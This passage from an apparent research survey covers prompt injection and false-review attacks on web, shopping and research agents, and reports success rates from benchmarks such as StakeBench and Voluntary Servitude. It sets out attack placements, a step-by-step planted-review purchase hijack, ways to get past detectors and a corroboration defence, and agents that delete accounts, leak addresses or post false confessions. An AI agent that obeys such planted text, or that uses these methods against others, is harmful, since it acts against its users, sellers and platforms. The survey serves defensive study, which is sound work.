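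Attacks placed in replies and comments worked best. Other posts soon pushed a new forum post down the page, so the agent never saw it, while a reply to an existing post stayed where the agent would look. WASP had avoided this problem by taking the agent straight to the right page.

The results also suggest that security through incompetence only partly explains why agents fail to finish attacks. When the planted text told agents to delete the user's forum account, GPT-4o began to comply in all five runs but finished in only one. GPT-4.1 began in four runs and finished in all four. Syros and colleagues observed that GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the next step was irreversible. This behavior is a safeguard, though not a dependable one.

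The software around the model also affected the results. In one of the two agents, a planner passes each step to a second component that operates the browser, and receives only a report of whether the step succeeded. The planner therefore could not monitor the second component's actions once an injection had taken control of it. This agent added an unauthorised collaborator to a code project in four of five runs, compared with two of five for the agent that used a single loop.

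In a direct comparison, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7 percent of 30 runs and WASP's fixed template in 20 percent. The comparison overstates MUZZLE's advantage, because Syros and colleagues chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injections, and the models were not the newest.

Anyone with an account could have posted nearly all of this text. The exception is an attack that stole the user's forum password by sending the agent to a fake verification page. The attacker needed only an account to post the reply that sent the agent there, but also had to run a website to host the page. The search requires access to the agent's traffic with its model, which anyone who runs a copy of the agent has.

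#### AgentVigil

The search in *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) uses much less information. Its only feedback is whether each attack succeeded, which an attacker could check, for example, by seeing whether a stolen file had arrived. The search starts from known attack templates, which a small language model shortens, expands, rephrases or combines. It favours versions that succeed often or work on tasks where earlier ones failed.

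AgentVigil was tested on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant with tools such as email, a calendar and cloud storage, and VWA-adv uses websites similar to WASP's.

| Benchmark and model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's starting collection | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from starting with better templates, which any attacker can collect from published work. The attacks that AgentVigil developed against o3-mini succeeded only 3 to 4 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less often than the handwritten attacks. On VWA-adv, simple defences removed nearly all of AgentVigil's advantage.

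Some placements in these benchmarks are not open to a stranger. Anyone can send an email and a seller can edit a listing, but planting text in a user's cloud storage requires the user to accept or open a shared file. Wang, Siu and colleagues also tested an attack that needs only an ordinary customer account, which they used to post a review of a screen protector in a local copy of a shop. The user had asked the agent to list reviewers who praised the product's resistance to fingerprints. The agent searched for the product, read the reviews and went to a web address the attacker had chosen.

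#### Mind the Web

Injections skilfully written by hand can work as well as those found by automated search. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) wrote injections that posed as help with the user's task, such as a notice that the page was out of date and that a fuller version existed elsewhere. They built a travel website, posted the text there as visitors' comments or images, and gave four agents tasks such as summarising the page. One agent joined the attacker's video call with the camera on, apparently to get a better summary. In a separate demonstration, the same agent posted a false confession of theft on the user's Twitter account.

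In a further experiment with one of the agents, the researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, and 80 to 100 percent succeeded. They sometimes adjusted the wording for a particular model, so these rates apply to tailored text. Several of the goals were also short, such as opening a link or abandoning the task, so the agent had little chance to fail partway through. All the demonstrations used comments that a registered visitor could post, but the paper's threat model also includes advertisements, which an account holder mostly cannot control.

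Operator was harder to exploit. It usually asked for confirmation before posting, unless the user had told it to handle the whole job alone. It was less likely to raise a warning when the planted text made a recommendation instead of giving an order. WASP's injections were urgent commands in capital letters, a style that later models may have learned to reject most easily.

### What a low score on fixed attacks shows

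The best evidence on this question comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Perplexity and Purdue University. A deployed browser agent encountered most of the benchmark's injections on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When the researchers replayed these injections unchanged against seven models, between 0.49 and 4 percent succeeded.

They then let an automated attacker revise each injection after analyzing why it had failed, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five models. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, so these rates do not show how often a typical comment would succeed. Some of the injections also sit in parts of a page that only the site's owner controls.

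The models' scores were within four points of each other before the revisions and up to 65 points apart afterwards. The unrevised attacks did not reveal the large difference between Sonnet 5 and most of the other models, so a developer who used those scores to choose a model would have been choosing almost at random.

A low score still shows that an attacker who copies known text will usually fail, and many attackers do copy. The collection suggests that most injections now on the web are of this weak kind, although it contains only those that a detector or a list of suspicious phrases flagged, and both could have missed subtler ones. A high score is more conclusive because it proves that the agent is vulnerable to existing text.

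Fixed tests also go out of date as attackers improve. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the attacker's goal into fragments that look incomplete on their own and left the agent to piece them together. Their method succeeded 61.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 30 percent for AgentVigil in the same tests.

An account holder can use such methods without alerting anyone, by testing attacks on a private copy of the site and the agent and posting only the version that worked. The attacker must still guess the user's task and get past any defences that the private copy lacks. But extra attempts take little effort, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state how many tries they allowed.

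## Reviews and listings in an online shop: the StakeBench experiments

An attack on a shopping agent can harm people other than the agent's user. If a planted review makes an agent buy a different kettle, the user may be happy with it, but the seller of the kettle the agent would otherwise have bought loses a sale. WASP measures only what happens to the user, so it would miss the seller's loss. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a benchmark that sorts attacks on shopping agents by whom they harm.

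### How StakeBench works

StakeBench runs on a working copy of an online shop, where agents can search, read reviews, fill a cart, check out with invented payment details and manage orders. The attacker may write reviews, choose their star ratings and supply product data as a seller would. As in WASP, the attacker cannot control the page layout or the agent.

The benchmark applies 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, for a total of 264 cases. Nine templates (108 cases) put the attacker's words directly into the user's request. An account holder cannot do this to another user's request, so these cases serve only as a comparison. The other 13 templates (156 cases) are indirect prompt injections, all planted in reviews.

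Wang, Li and colleagues tested two agent systems, BrowserUse, which runs a single loop, and NanoBrowser, which has separate parts for planning and navigation. They paired each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran every case three times, for 3,168 attacked runs in total. GPT-5 also judged the results, based on the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Human reviewers checked half the runs and agreed with about 91 percent of its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded.

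Indirect injections succeeded in 41.67 percent of runs with NanoBrowser and GPT-5, and in 68.59 percent with NanoBrowser and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two BrowserUse combinations fell in between, at about 53 and 54 percent. Changing the model shifted the success rate by about 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, so the model alone is a poor indicator of how safe a shopping agent is.

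In WASP, agents completed at most 17 percent of attacks. The rates in StakeBench are higher, likely in part because its users often ask the agent to read reviews and act on them.

### Harm to users, sellers and the platform

| Intended victim | Attack succeeded (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) | User's task disrupted (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% / 50.5% | 18.5% / 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% / 56.7% | 35.0% / 38.7% |
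| Platform | 48.2% / 46.1% | 34.6% / 35.4% |

Attacks on users are meant to make the agent publish private details, buy a different product or alter an order. Attacks on sellers are meant to produce a biased recommendation, a damaging review, a cancelled purchase or duplicate orders.

The platform's figures are harder to interpret. Only one indirect template targets the platform alone, by making the agent loop between product pages. The rest of the row comes from attacks on users and sellers. Every successful one also counts, by definition, as at least one harm to the platform, such as the agent obeying a fake official notice, so the row does not measure how often the platform lost anything.

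The averages also combine very different results for different goals. GPT-5 published the user's order or personal details in only one of 144 runs across the two agents, but it bought the attacker's preferred product in 130 of 144. Buying a recommended alternative looks like part of a shopping task, while publishing an address does not.

GPT-5 did not resist every hijacking. In BrowserUse, one template that made claims about delivery problems got it to change the shipping address in 32 of 36 runs. Another template with the same goal succeeded in one of 36 runs, so the attacker's pretext mattered a great deal.

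### When the attack succeeds and the task still completes

StakeBench records separately whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the user's task was disrupted. This gives four outcomes:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task completes** | Robust behaviour | Stealthy parasitism |
| **User's task is disrupted** | Misaligned disruption | Compounded failure |

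One template is designed to make the agent place three orders for something the user wants to order once. An agent that places one order counts as robust. Two orders count as misaligned disruption, because the attacker's exact goal has failed but the user has still paid twice. Three orders count as a compounded failure.

Stealthy parasitism occurs when, for instance, an agent buys the right product but also posts the user's address in a public review. The user is not watching the agent work. They will probably check whether the order went through, but they have no reason to open the product's reviews. A changed shipping address is easier to notice, but a user who does not read the order confirmation may learn of it only when the parcel fails to arrive.

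Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in fewer than a fifth of runs. A shop or agent developer who looked only for failed orders would miss many of these attacks.

### From a planted review to an order

The following case uses one of the templates for substitute purchases:

1. The attacker posts a review of product A. It poses as authoritative guidance and names product B as the one to buy.
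2. A user asks an agent to find product A, check its reviews and buy it with the saved payment and shipping details. The user allows a different purchase if the reviews recommend one.
3. The agent finds product A and reads its reviews. Only the planted one recommends B.
4. The agent finds product B, puts it in the cart and checks out.
5. The agent reports that it has bought B, perhaps adding that the reviews recommended it.

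The user has paid for a product that the attacker chose, which may be worse or more expensive. An attentive user would notice the change, but the agent can give an explanation that matches the user's instructions. Product A's seller has lost a sale and will probably never find out why. The shop still earns its share, but its reviews are now less reliable for other customers. If the attacker sells product B, they have gained a customer just by writing a review.

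With GPT-5, this template succeeded in all 36 runs in BrowserUse and 30 of 36 in NanoBrowser. StakeBench counted the user's task as complete every time, because the user had permitted a substitute.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested which conditions made substitute-purchase attacks succeed. The attacks succeeded 71 to 79 percent of the time when the attacker's product belonged to the category the user wanted, and 28 to 31 percent when it did not. They also succeeded more often when the user's wording gave the agent more freedom. In one test, the success rate fell from 78 percent to 66 percent without the user's explicit permission to complete the purchase, and to 61 percent without the mention of being in a hurry.

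### How far the results apply to real shops

StakeBench's shop has no moderators, whereas real shops would remove some of the planted reviews before an agent read them. A planted review also appears among fewer other reviews than it would in a real shop. In one example, the attack changes a product's displayed rating from five stars to one, which a single reviewer could not do to a product with thousands of ratings.

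The rates are probably also higher than they would be for the average hostile review, because Wang, Li and colleagues selected the attack templates. They started with a much larger pool and kept attacks that were plausible, distinct and reliable in pilot runs. The pilots used other models, so the selection did not specifically favour attacks on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

BrowserUse made the attacker's purchase in 70.8 percent of runs when it started from the shop's homepage, and in 97.2 percent when the researchers placed it directly at the planted text. In some of the runs that started from the homepage, the agent went wrong before it reached the text. More capable agents will make fewer of these early mistakes, so they will encounter planted text more often.

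### What a seller can do that a reviewer cannot

An agent may not see a particular review, because a page has many and the shop may rank it low. But the agent has to look at some of the seller's title, description, price and images to consider the product, so the seller's text is much more likely to reach the model.

Changing a product's image can sway an agent even when the text stays the same. In a separate experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues asked BrowserUse with GPT-5 to pick the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. They added false bestseller badges to the picture of the least popular pack. The rate at which the agent chose that pack rose from 10 to 77 percent over 30 runs. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the rate was 23 percent. This was a small test of one product. It also relied on changing the main product image, which a reviewer cannot do.

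Sellers can also profit from influencing a model, because they set the price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of headphones or coffee machines that matched in price, ratings and specifications. They added a sentence to one description, such as a claim that the product was a bestseller, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials across seven models. With each of six additions, models chose the product at least 95 percent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. With the strongest addition, a seller could charge about a fifth more than a rival with an otherwise identical product and still win half the sales.

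Such claims are ordinary advertising when they are true, but an attacker can go further. In one *AgentLAB* (2026) example, persuasive text planted in search results and on product pages led an agent to buy a $49.99 shirt when others cost about $14. Without the planted text, agents chose a suitable product at close to the lowest price.

A seller can also use their own listing to make claims about a rival. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this on software package registries, where publishers describe their own packages much as sellers describe goods. One publisher falsely stated that a competing package was no longer being actively developed. Across thirteen agents, the claim changed 50.7 percent of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100 percent. The effect may differ in shops, because registry users care more than shoppers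 about whether a product will continue to be developed.

Sellers who use agents to write their listings may mislead buyers without intending to. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents were told only to compete, and every model tested as a seller began to claim more than its tools could deliver. One model's claims became so inflated that buyers' agents ended up choosing by position in the list.

### Agents choosing between sellers

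In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to study what happens when agents represent both customers and businesses. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

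To test manipulation, the researchers compared an honest business description with five dishonest ones. Three used fake awards, invented popularity or fear of competitors. The other two contained prompt injections, and the stronger one claimed that rival restaurants were under investigation or closed because of disease. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

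Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the injections almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made fewer than one of the three payments to the dishonest business, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and injections often redirected all their payments. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked fairly safe here but was vulnerable in StakeBench, where the planted text was tailored to a particular shopping task.

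Businesses could win more easily, and without making false claims, by replying first. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Only a seller can exploit this, because reviewers do not send proposals.

Customers can attack sellers' agents too. In the follow-up *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues had a buyer's agent negotiate for coffee beans using absurd stories, such as an international treaty that capped the price. They generated about 30,000 of these strategies from Wikipedia articles. The seller's agent lost money in 0.2 percent of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5 percent with GPT-5 and 17.1 percent with the small model Qwen3-4B. In 1,000 rounds without such stories, GPT-5 never made a losing deal.

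#### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested newer models with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records an agent's purchases in signed documents. A merchant's product description falsely claimed, for example, that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. Unlike an ordinary marketplace seller, the merchant in this test runs its own server, but the attack needed only the description.

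| Model | Chose the expensive product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Seventeen Google models ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and the more expensive Pro versions were not safer. The resulting orders passed every check on the signed documents, because each order named a real product at its displayed price. As in stealthy parasitism, the purchases looked normal afterwards.

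When the merchant's text ordered the agent to promote a product instead of just planting a claim, recent Claude Opus models obeyed in 3 to 4 percent of cases, while two of xAI's Grok models obeyed in 52 and 59 percent. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also found large differences between models. When text falsely claimed authority over a simulated merchant, the merchant gave goods away or sold them for almost nothing in 9 of 15 runs with Gemini, 3 with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Opus.

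Claude Opus 5 took the merchant's description into account in the payment test and still had a low rate. In the replies that Louck and colleagues reviewed, it treated the description as a claim to verify. It asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, suggested a third option or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

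## Reviews that steer an agent without giving it a command

Claude Opus 5 treated a merchant's description as a claim to check, but many agents accept what strangers write as evidence. An attacker can therefore steer them with a false statement, without giving any instruction. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) posted fake reviews that reported safety hazards at the attacker's competitors. The agents judged those businesses unsafe, ruled them out and recommended the attacker's business instead.

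### False reports of danger

The researchers built a page of reviews and listings for each of ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers, cooking classes and wineries. Every page included LocalGems, an invented business that served as the attacker's listing. A quarter of the reviews on each page were the attacker's. Six models read the pages and answered 500 requests, 50 per service, such as one for a reliable history guide. An attack succeeded if the model named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation.

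In each planted review, the writer described a visit, made a claim about the businesses and recommended LocalGems. The researchers compared three kinds of claim:

- **Safety:** a competitor had endangered its customers, for example by abandoning a family during a medical emergency.
- **Authority:** an official body had endorsed LocalGems.
- **Attribute:** the writer had compared the businesses and found LocalGems better in specific ways, such as its guide's knowledge.

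The safety review printed in the paper ends by urging readers to choose LocalGems. That sentence is an imperative, but it is addressed to other travellers, as imperatives in genuine reviews often are.

| Model | Safety | Attribute | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
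| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The researchers put other texts in the same places on the page to test whether any negative or positive review would have the same effect.

| Planted reviews | LocalGems recommended |
|---|---|
| Safety hazards at competitors | 60.4% |
| Ethical misconduct by competitors | 8.2% |
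| Praise for LocalGems, with no complaints | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

These rows do not all cover the same models. Misconduct complaints were tested on four models, the praise and clean pages on three, and safety claims on all six, where they succeeded about 66 percent of the time. On each of the four models tested with both, safety claims succeeded more often than misconduct complaints, by 23 to 84 percentage points, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap.

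Zendel and colleagues conclude that the safety framing drives the agent's choice. That fits the comparison with misconduct, but specific comparisons of quality also worked. They succeeded 74 to 88 percent of the time on five models, and more often than safety claims on four of them. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was most vulnerable to false hazards.

The kinds of claim differed more clearly in how they worked. When a safety claim succeeded, the model had usually disqualified a competitor, in 97 to 99 percent of cases on four models and 70 to 75 percent on the other two. This happened in at most 28 percent of successes with attribute claims, where the models usually kept every business in consideration and ranked LocalGems first. Another language model labelled these answers. A person who checked 100 of them agreed with its labels for the recommendation 90 percent of the time,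 but less often with its labels for the reasoning, so the success rates are more reliable than the findings about how the models chose.

An attacker would rarely write a quarter of the reviews on a real page, but in one test a few worked nearly as well. On a page of 120 reviews, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time with four planted reviews and 78 percent with 32. The test covered one service and two models. Gemini nearly always chose LocalGems, while Grok's rate rose from 52 percent with four planted reviews to 64 percent with 32. Fake upvotes made little difference.

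### Success behind a detector

Many services run a detector on incoming text before the agent reads it. Zendel and colleagues estimated how often an attack would succeed behind one by multiplying two numbers: the success rate without a detector, and the share of planted texts that the detector passes. For Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, the results were:

- false safety reviews: 60.4% × 78% = 47.1%
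- ordinary injections: 66.0% × 16% = 10.6%

Without a detector, the injections worked slightly better than the false reviews. With the detector Lakera Guard in place, the false reviews worked 4.4 times as well as the injections. ProtectAI's detector let through every false review and 54 percent of the injections, which made the false reviews 1.7 times as effective as the injections.

The detectors judged reviews one at a time, and each page held several planted ones, but the multiplication treats an attack as a single text that either passes or fails. Suppose a page held eight planted reviews, each with an independent chance of passing. If Lakera Guard removed only the reviews it flagged, at least one injection would reach the model about 75 percent of the time. If it blocked the whole page after flagging one review, all eight false reviews would pass only about 14 percent of the time. But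 blocking whole pages would also block some with no planted reviews, because Lakera Guard flagged 8 percent of genuine reviews. The pass rates show that both detectors recognise commands far better than false testimony, but not how often either attack would succeed on a real page.

### Tests on browser products

Zendel and colleagues also put a page with planted reviews on a website they controlled and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

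| Product | Chose the attacker's listing after a false hazard | After an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |

Comet, which a Reddit comment had hijacked in 2025, never chose the attacker's listing after an injection but chose it in 12 of 20 trials after a false hazard warning. One page and 20 trials are too few to rank the products, but they show that the attack works outside the researchers' own set-up.

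These agents read a page that was already open, but an agent that searches for its own sources might never see the planted reviews. In a test with two services and one model, two of the nine or ten available pages contained planted reviews. With a search system that matched keywords, the attack succeeded 30 to 57 percent of the time, depending on how many pages the system retrieved. With one that matched by meaning, it succeeded 1 to 31 percent of the time. Most of that variation came from how often the model received a planted page, because once it had one, it usually chose LocalGems in about half to two-thirds of cases.

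### Requiring independent support

The researchers then added an instruction to the agent's system prompt to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were similar in wording, timing or story. Under this instruction, the agent could mention an unverified claim but needed independent support before rejecting a business because of it.

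Across three models and three services, the instruction cut the attack success rate from 68.4 to 3.6 percent. The models still mentioned the hazard in 98 percent of their answers, but the share of answers in which they rejected a competitor because of it fell from 91 to 4 percent.

The drawback is that a true warning also has to wait for support. If one customer reports faulty equipment at a diving centre, the agent may keep recommending the centre until someone else reports it too. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, which tested 13 models with false web pages that promoted products and services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the attackers' choices. But when users asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, which is real, the model rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons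 in eight of ten cases, although nobody had planted anything.

### What an attacker with several accounts could do

The attacker in the corroboration test did not know about the instruction. Zendel and colleagues do not establish how well the instruction would work against an attacker who did, but its wording suggests several ways around it.

An attacker could make the accounts look less alike by varying their wording, dates and stories, which takes little effort because a language model can write the reviews. The attacker could also post enough reviews that they no longer form a small minority, but this is harder. On a page with 116 genuine reviews, an attacker would need about 39 fake ones to make up a quarter of the total, and the platform can see account histories that the agent cannot.

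The experiment does not show which condition stopped the attack. The planted reviews made up a quarter of each page, which is not a small minority, so the models may have relied mainly on the reviews' similarity to one another. If so, rewording them to be less alike might restore much of the attack's success.

The attacker's third option, which needs no extra accounts, is to switch to comparisons of quality. The instruction covers only safety claims, and quality comparisons already worked better on most of the models.

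Other experiments suggest that several different sources are more persuasive than one source repeated. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three distinct sources that supported a false recommendation, and the attack's success rate rose from 39 to 55 to 77 percent. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. Some of the sources imitated institutions or news sites, which an account holder usually could not do, but others imitated forum posts.

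Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a cautious agent against apparent agreement in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They planted pages about invented brands and tested ten agents with and without a prompt that urged caution. Among agents that saw a fake brand, the prompt raised the share that looked for and found independent evidence from about 2 to 17 percent. They still endorsed the brand 29 percent of the time when the pages simply asserted its merits, and 39 percent when the pages added ratings, certificates and user feedback. The agents checked equally often in both cases, but changed their answers less often after checking when the false claim seemed well supported. The rates are not directly comparable with those in *Voluntary Servitude*, which used a different prompt and task, but they give reason to doubt that 3.6 percent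 would hold against a determined attacker.

The same paper describes a case outside the laboratory. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread false expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

Developers can also directly limit the influence an attacker gains by repeating a claim. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) proposes doing this with a recommendation system that combines repeated claims about a product. An attacker might avoid this limit by having each account report a different fault.

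### Persuasion combined with commands

Attackers can also use persuasion to make a command more effective. Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested this in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), using copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, Amazon, DoorDash and Upwork. They planted text in places users can edit, such as a profile or the location of a calendar event.

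TRAP pairs 18 ordinary tasks with 35 texts, making 630 cases. Each text combines one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. The principles include authority, scarcity and social proof (the suggestion that many others have done the same). An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to another website. A successful attack is hijacking because the user's task did not call for the click.

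TRAP does not test persuasion without commands, because all its texts include a request for that click. In one example, an event's location field contained what looked like an administrator's notice, with a claim that the reader had to accept certain terms before viewing the event and a list of steps to follow. The five manipulation techniques vary in how openly they command the model. Some use a line of reasoning or a series of examples, while one is an instruction to disregard earlier instructions.

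The attacks succeeded in 25 percent of runs on average, ranging from 13 percent with GPT-5 to 43 percent with DeepSeek-R1. Openly telling the model to disregard its instructions worked in about 15 percent of runs, half the rate of the three best techniques. Among the persuasion principles, social proof was the most effective, at about 32 percent, and an appeal to shared identity was the least effective, at about 18 percent.

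The average is probably too high for an account holder, because few sites let users post working buttons. In a direct comparison on the Gmail copy, buttons succeeded 46 to 66 percent of the time across three models and links 6 to 9 percent. But an account holder can easily fit the wording to the task. When Korgul and colleagues replaced a general phrase about viewing content with one about the details of the event, the success rate on one calendar task rose from 3 to 19 percent.

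### Ordinary deception or a weakness in the agent

Researchers disagree about whether false reviews without commands are attacks on the agent. Piet and colleagues count a review as an attack if it tells the model to ignore the user's budget and buy $2,000 headphones. They do not count positive reviews that an attacker posts for the second-best pair within the budget, because this "could also trick a human". Villa and Tan call fake reviews a platform moderation problem that existed long before web agents.

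This position rests on three premises:

1. The agent is still doing the user's task. It weighs the reviews, as the user wanted, and reaches a bad result because the evidence is false.
2. The same reviews would mislead a person.
3. If a text misleads people and agents alike, the problem lies in the content, and the platform should deal with it.

#### Whether false evidence explains the result

The first premise fits *Voluntary Servitude* well. The user asked for a good business, and an agent that believed the reports of danger had a reason to avoid the competitors.

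Reviews can steer a model without giving it any relevant evidence. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gave five open models 24 shopping tasks in which the user's requirements and the listed specifications determined one correct product. It then added reviews about other matters, such as packaging and appearance. These reviews more than doubled the probability that the models would choose the wrong product. Praising the wrong product raised that probability by 19 percentage points, and criticising it raised it by 17. Simply mentioning the product seems to have made the models favour it, since a false belief about the product would not easily explain why criticism helped.

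#### Whether the agent's dispositions matter

Zendel and colleagues attribute their results to the models' tendency to avoid harm, which developers deliberately train into them. Their main evidence is that a false report of a hazard worked far better than an accusation of misconduct. But a parent choosing a guide would probably also care more about a family abandoned in an emergency than about dishonest business practices. The comparison therefore shows what influences the agent, but not that the agent is easier to influence than a person.

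The differences between models are better evidence. The same safety reviews succeeded 22.5 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86.5 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which suggests that the result depends on the model as well as the text. People also differ in how easily they are fooled, but a developer can change a model for everyone who uses it.

Chen and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to resist commands but not misleading evidence. In one test, they hid text in a web page's code, something an account holder normally could not do. Against Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands succeeded 2.3 percent of the time and hidden false evidence 18.2 percent. This supports their argument for that model, but several other models resisted both.

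Zheng and colleagues also found that accounts of past failures can make models much more cautious. In a set of workplace decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious of two options about half the time without such an account, but almost never after reading one. Some extra caution may be reasonable, but an attacker could exploit a response this strong by inventing failures.

#### Whether the platform alone is responsible

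The third premise is the weakest, because the platform and the agent's developer can both be responsible for a problem. In *Voluntary Servitude*, one added instruction removed most of the attack's success without any platform having to delete a review. The developer also has more reason to act when many customers use the same model, because a few reviews can mislead all of them in the same way. A customer who leaves the choice to an agent may never see the reviews that influenced it.

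Villa and Tan do not leave everything to platforms either. Their own defence limits what an agent can see and do, so it cannot stop a false review from affecting a choice that requires reading reviews. They say the right answer to such attacks is better reasoning by the model. Their disagreement with Zendel and colleagues is therefore partly about what to call the problem.

### The missing comparison with human readers

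Researchers could test the second premise, that the same reviews would mislead a person. The existing evidence is mixed.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people and models to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. People were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and models did no better. People tended to distrust positive reviews and were especially poor at recognising fake negative ones, the kind an attacker would write to invent a product hazard. Because the task was to spot fakes, these results do not show how much such reviews influence shoppers, who may give a review little weight even if they cannot tell whether it is fake.

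Field data suggest that people react only mildly to safety warnings. *Safety Reviews on Airbnb* (Culotta, Jin and colleagues, 2023) followed listings in five American cities before and after guests complained about safety. A complaint about the property itself reduced its occupancy by 2.41 percent. In the corroboration experiment, undefended agents rejected a competitor in 91 percent of answers. The gap is large, but the situations were very different. Many Airbnb guests would not have read the complaint, most of the genuine complaints were probably milder than the invented ones, and no group of reviewers was recommending a rival.

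Direct comparisons of people and agents mostly concern dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), these designs worked on agents 60 to 79 percent of the time and on people 31 percent of the time. For social proof, which included questionable testimonials, the rates were 60 to 94 percent for agents and 18 percent for people. But *SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference. Its 29 human participants avoided the dark patterns 67.5 percent of the time, and its five agents avoided them 62 to 68 percent of the time. Site owners create most dark patterns, so neither study settles whether reviews sway agents more than people.

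Evidence from shopping choices suggests that agents are easier to influence than people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) measured how strongly choices responded to differences between products and to persuasive cues. The average response was about 7 percent for people and higher for every model. The persuasive cues were brief sales messages, though, not reports of danger.

A decisive experiment would give people and agents the same requests and the same pages in four versions: with planted reviews that describe false hazards, with planted complaints of misconduct, with planted plain praise, and with no planted reviews. Each participant would see one version and choose a business, with something at stake. The researchers would not reveal that the study was about fake reviews. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) took similar care when it tested people on the same websites,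 tasks and 16 dark patterns as agents. One group of people would have to read the whole page and another would browse as usual, so that the researchers could distinguish people who discounted a false warning from those who never saw it.

No such experiment appears to have been published. If false hazards changed the choices of people who read the whole page about as often as they changed the agents' choices, the second premise would hold for these reviews. If people changed their choices much less often, the difference would have to come from the agents' own dispositions. The answer might also depend on the model, since people could be harder to mislead than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but easier to mislead than Claude Haiku 4.5.

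## Reddit comments that end up in research reports

A comment in a popular Reddit thread can reach agents working on many different questions, because their searches often lead to the same few discussions, whereas a false review misleads only agents that read that shop's or travel service's page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured this overlap, then tested whether one short recommendation planted in such a thread would appear in the agents' reports. The planted text was meant to steer the agents but contained no commands.

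### From one question to a cited report

A deep-research agent answers a question with a long report that cites web pages. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into four parts: splitting the question into smaller ones, searching for sources, keeping notes on the findings and writing the report. The agent usually repeats the earlier parts several times, because it finds more to search for as it reads.

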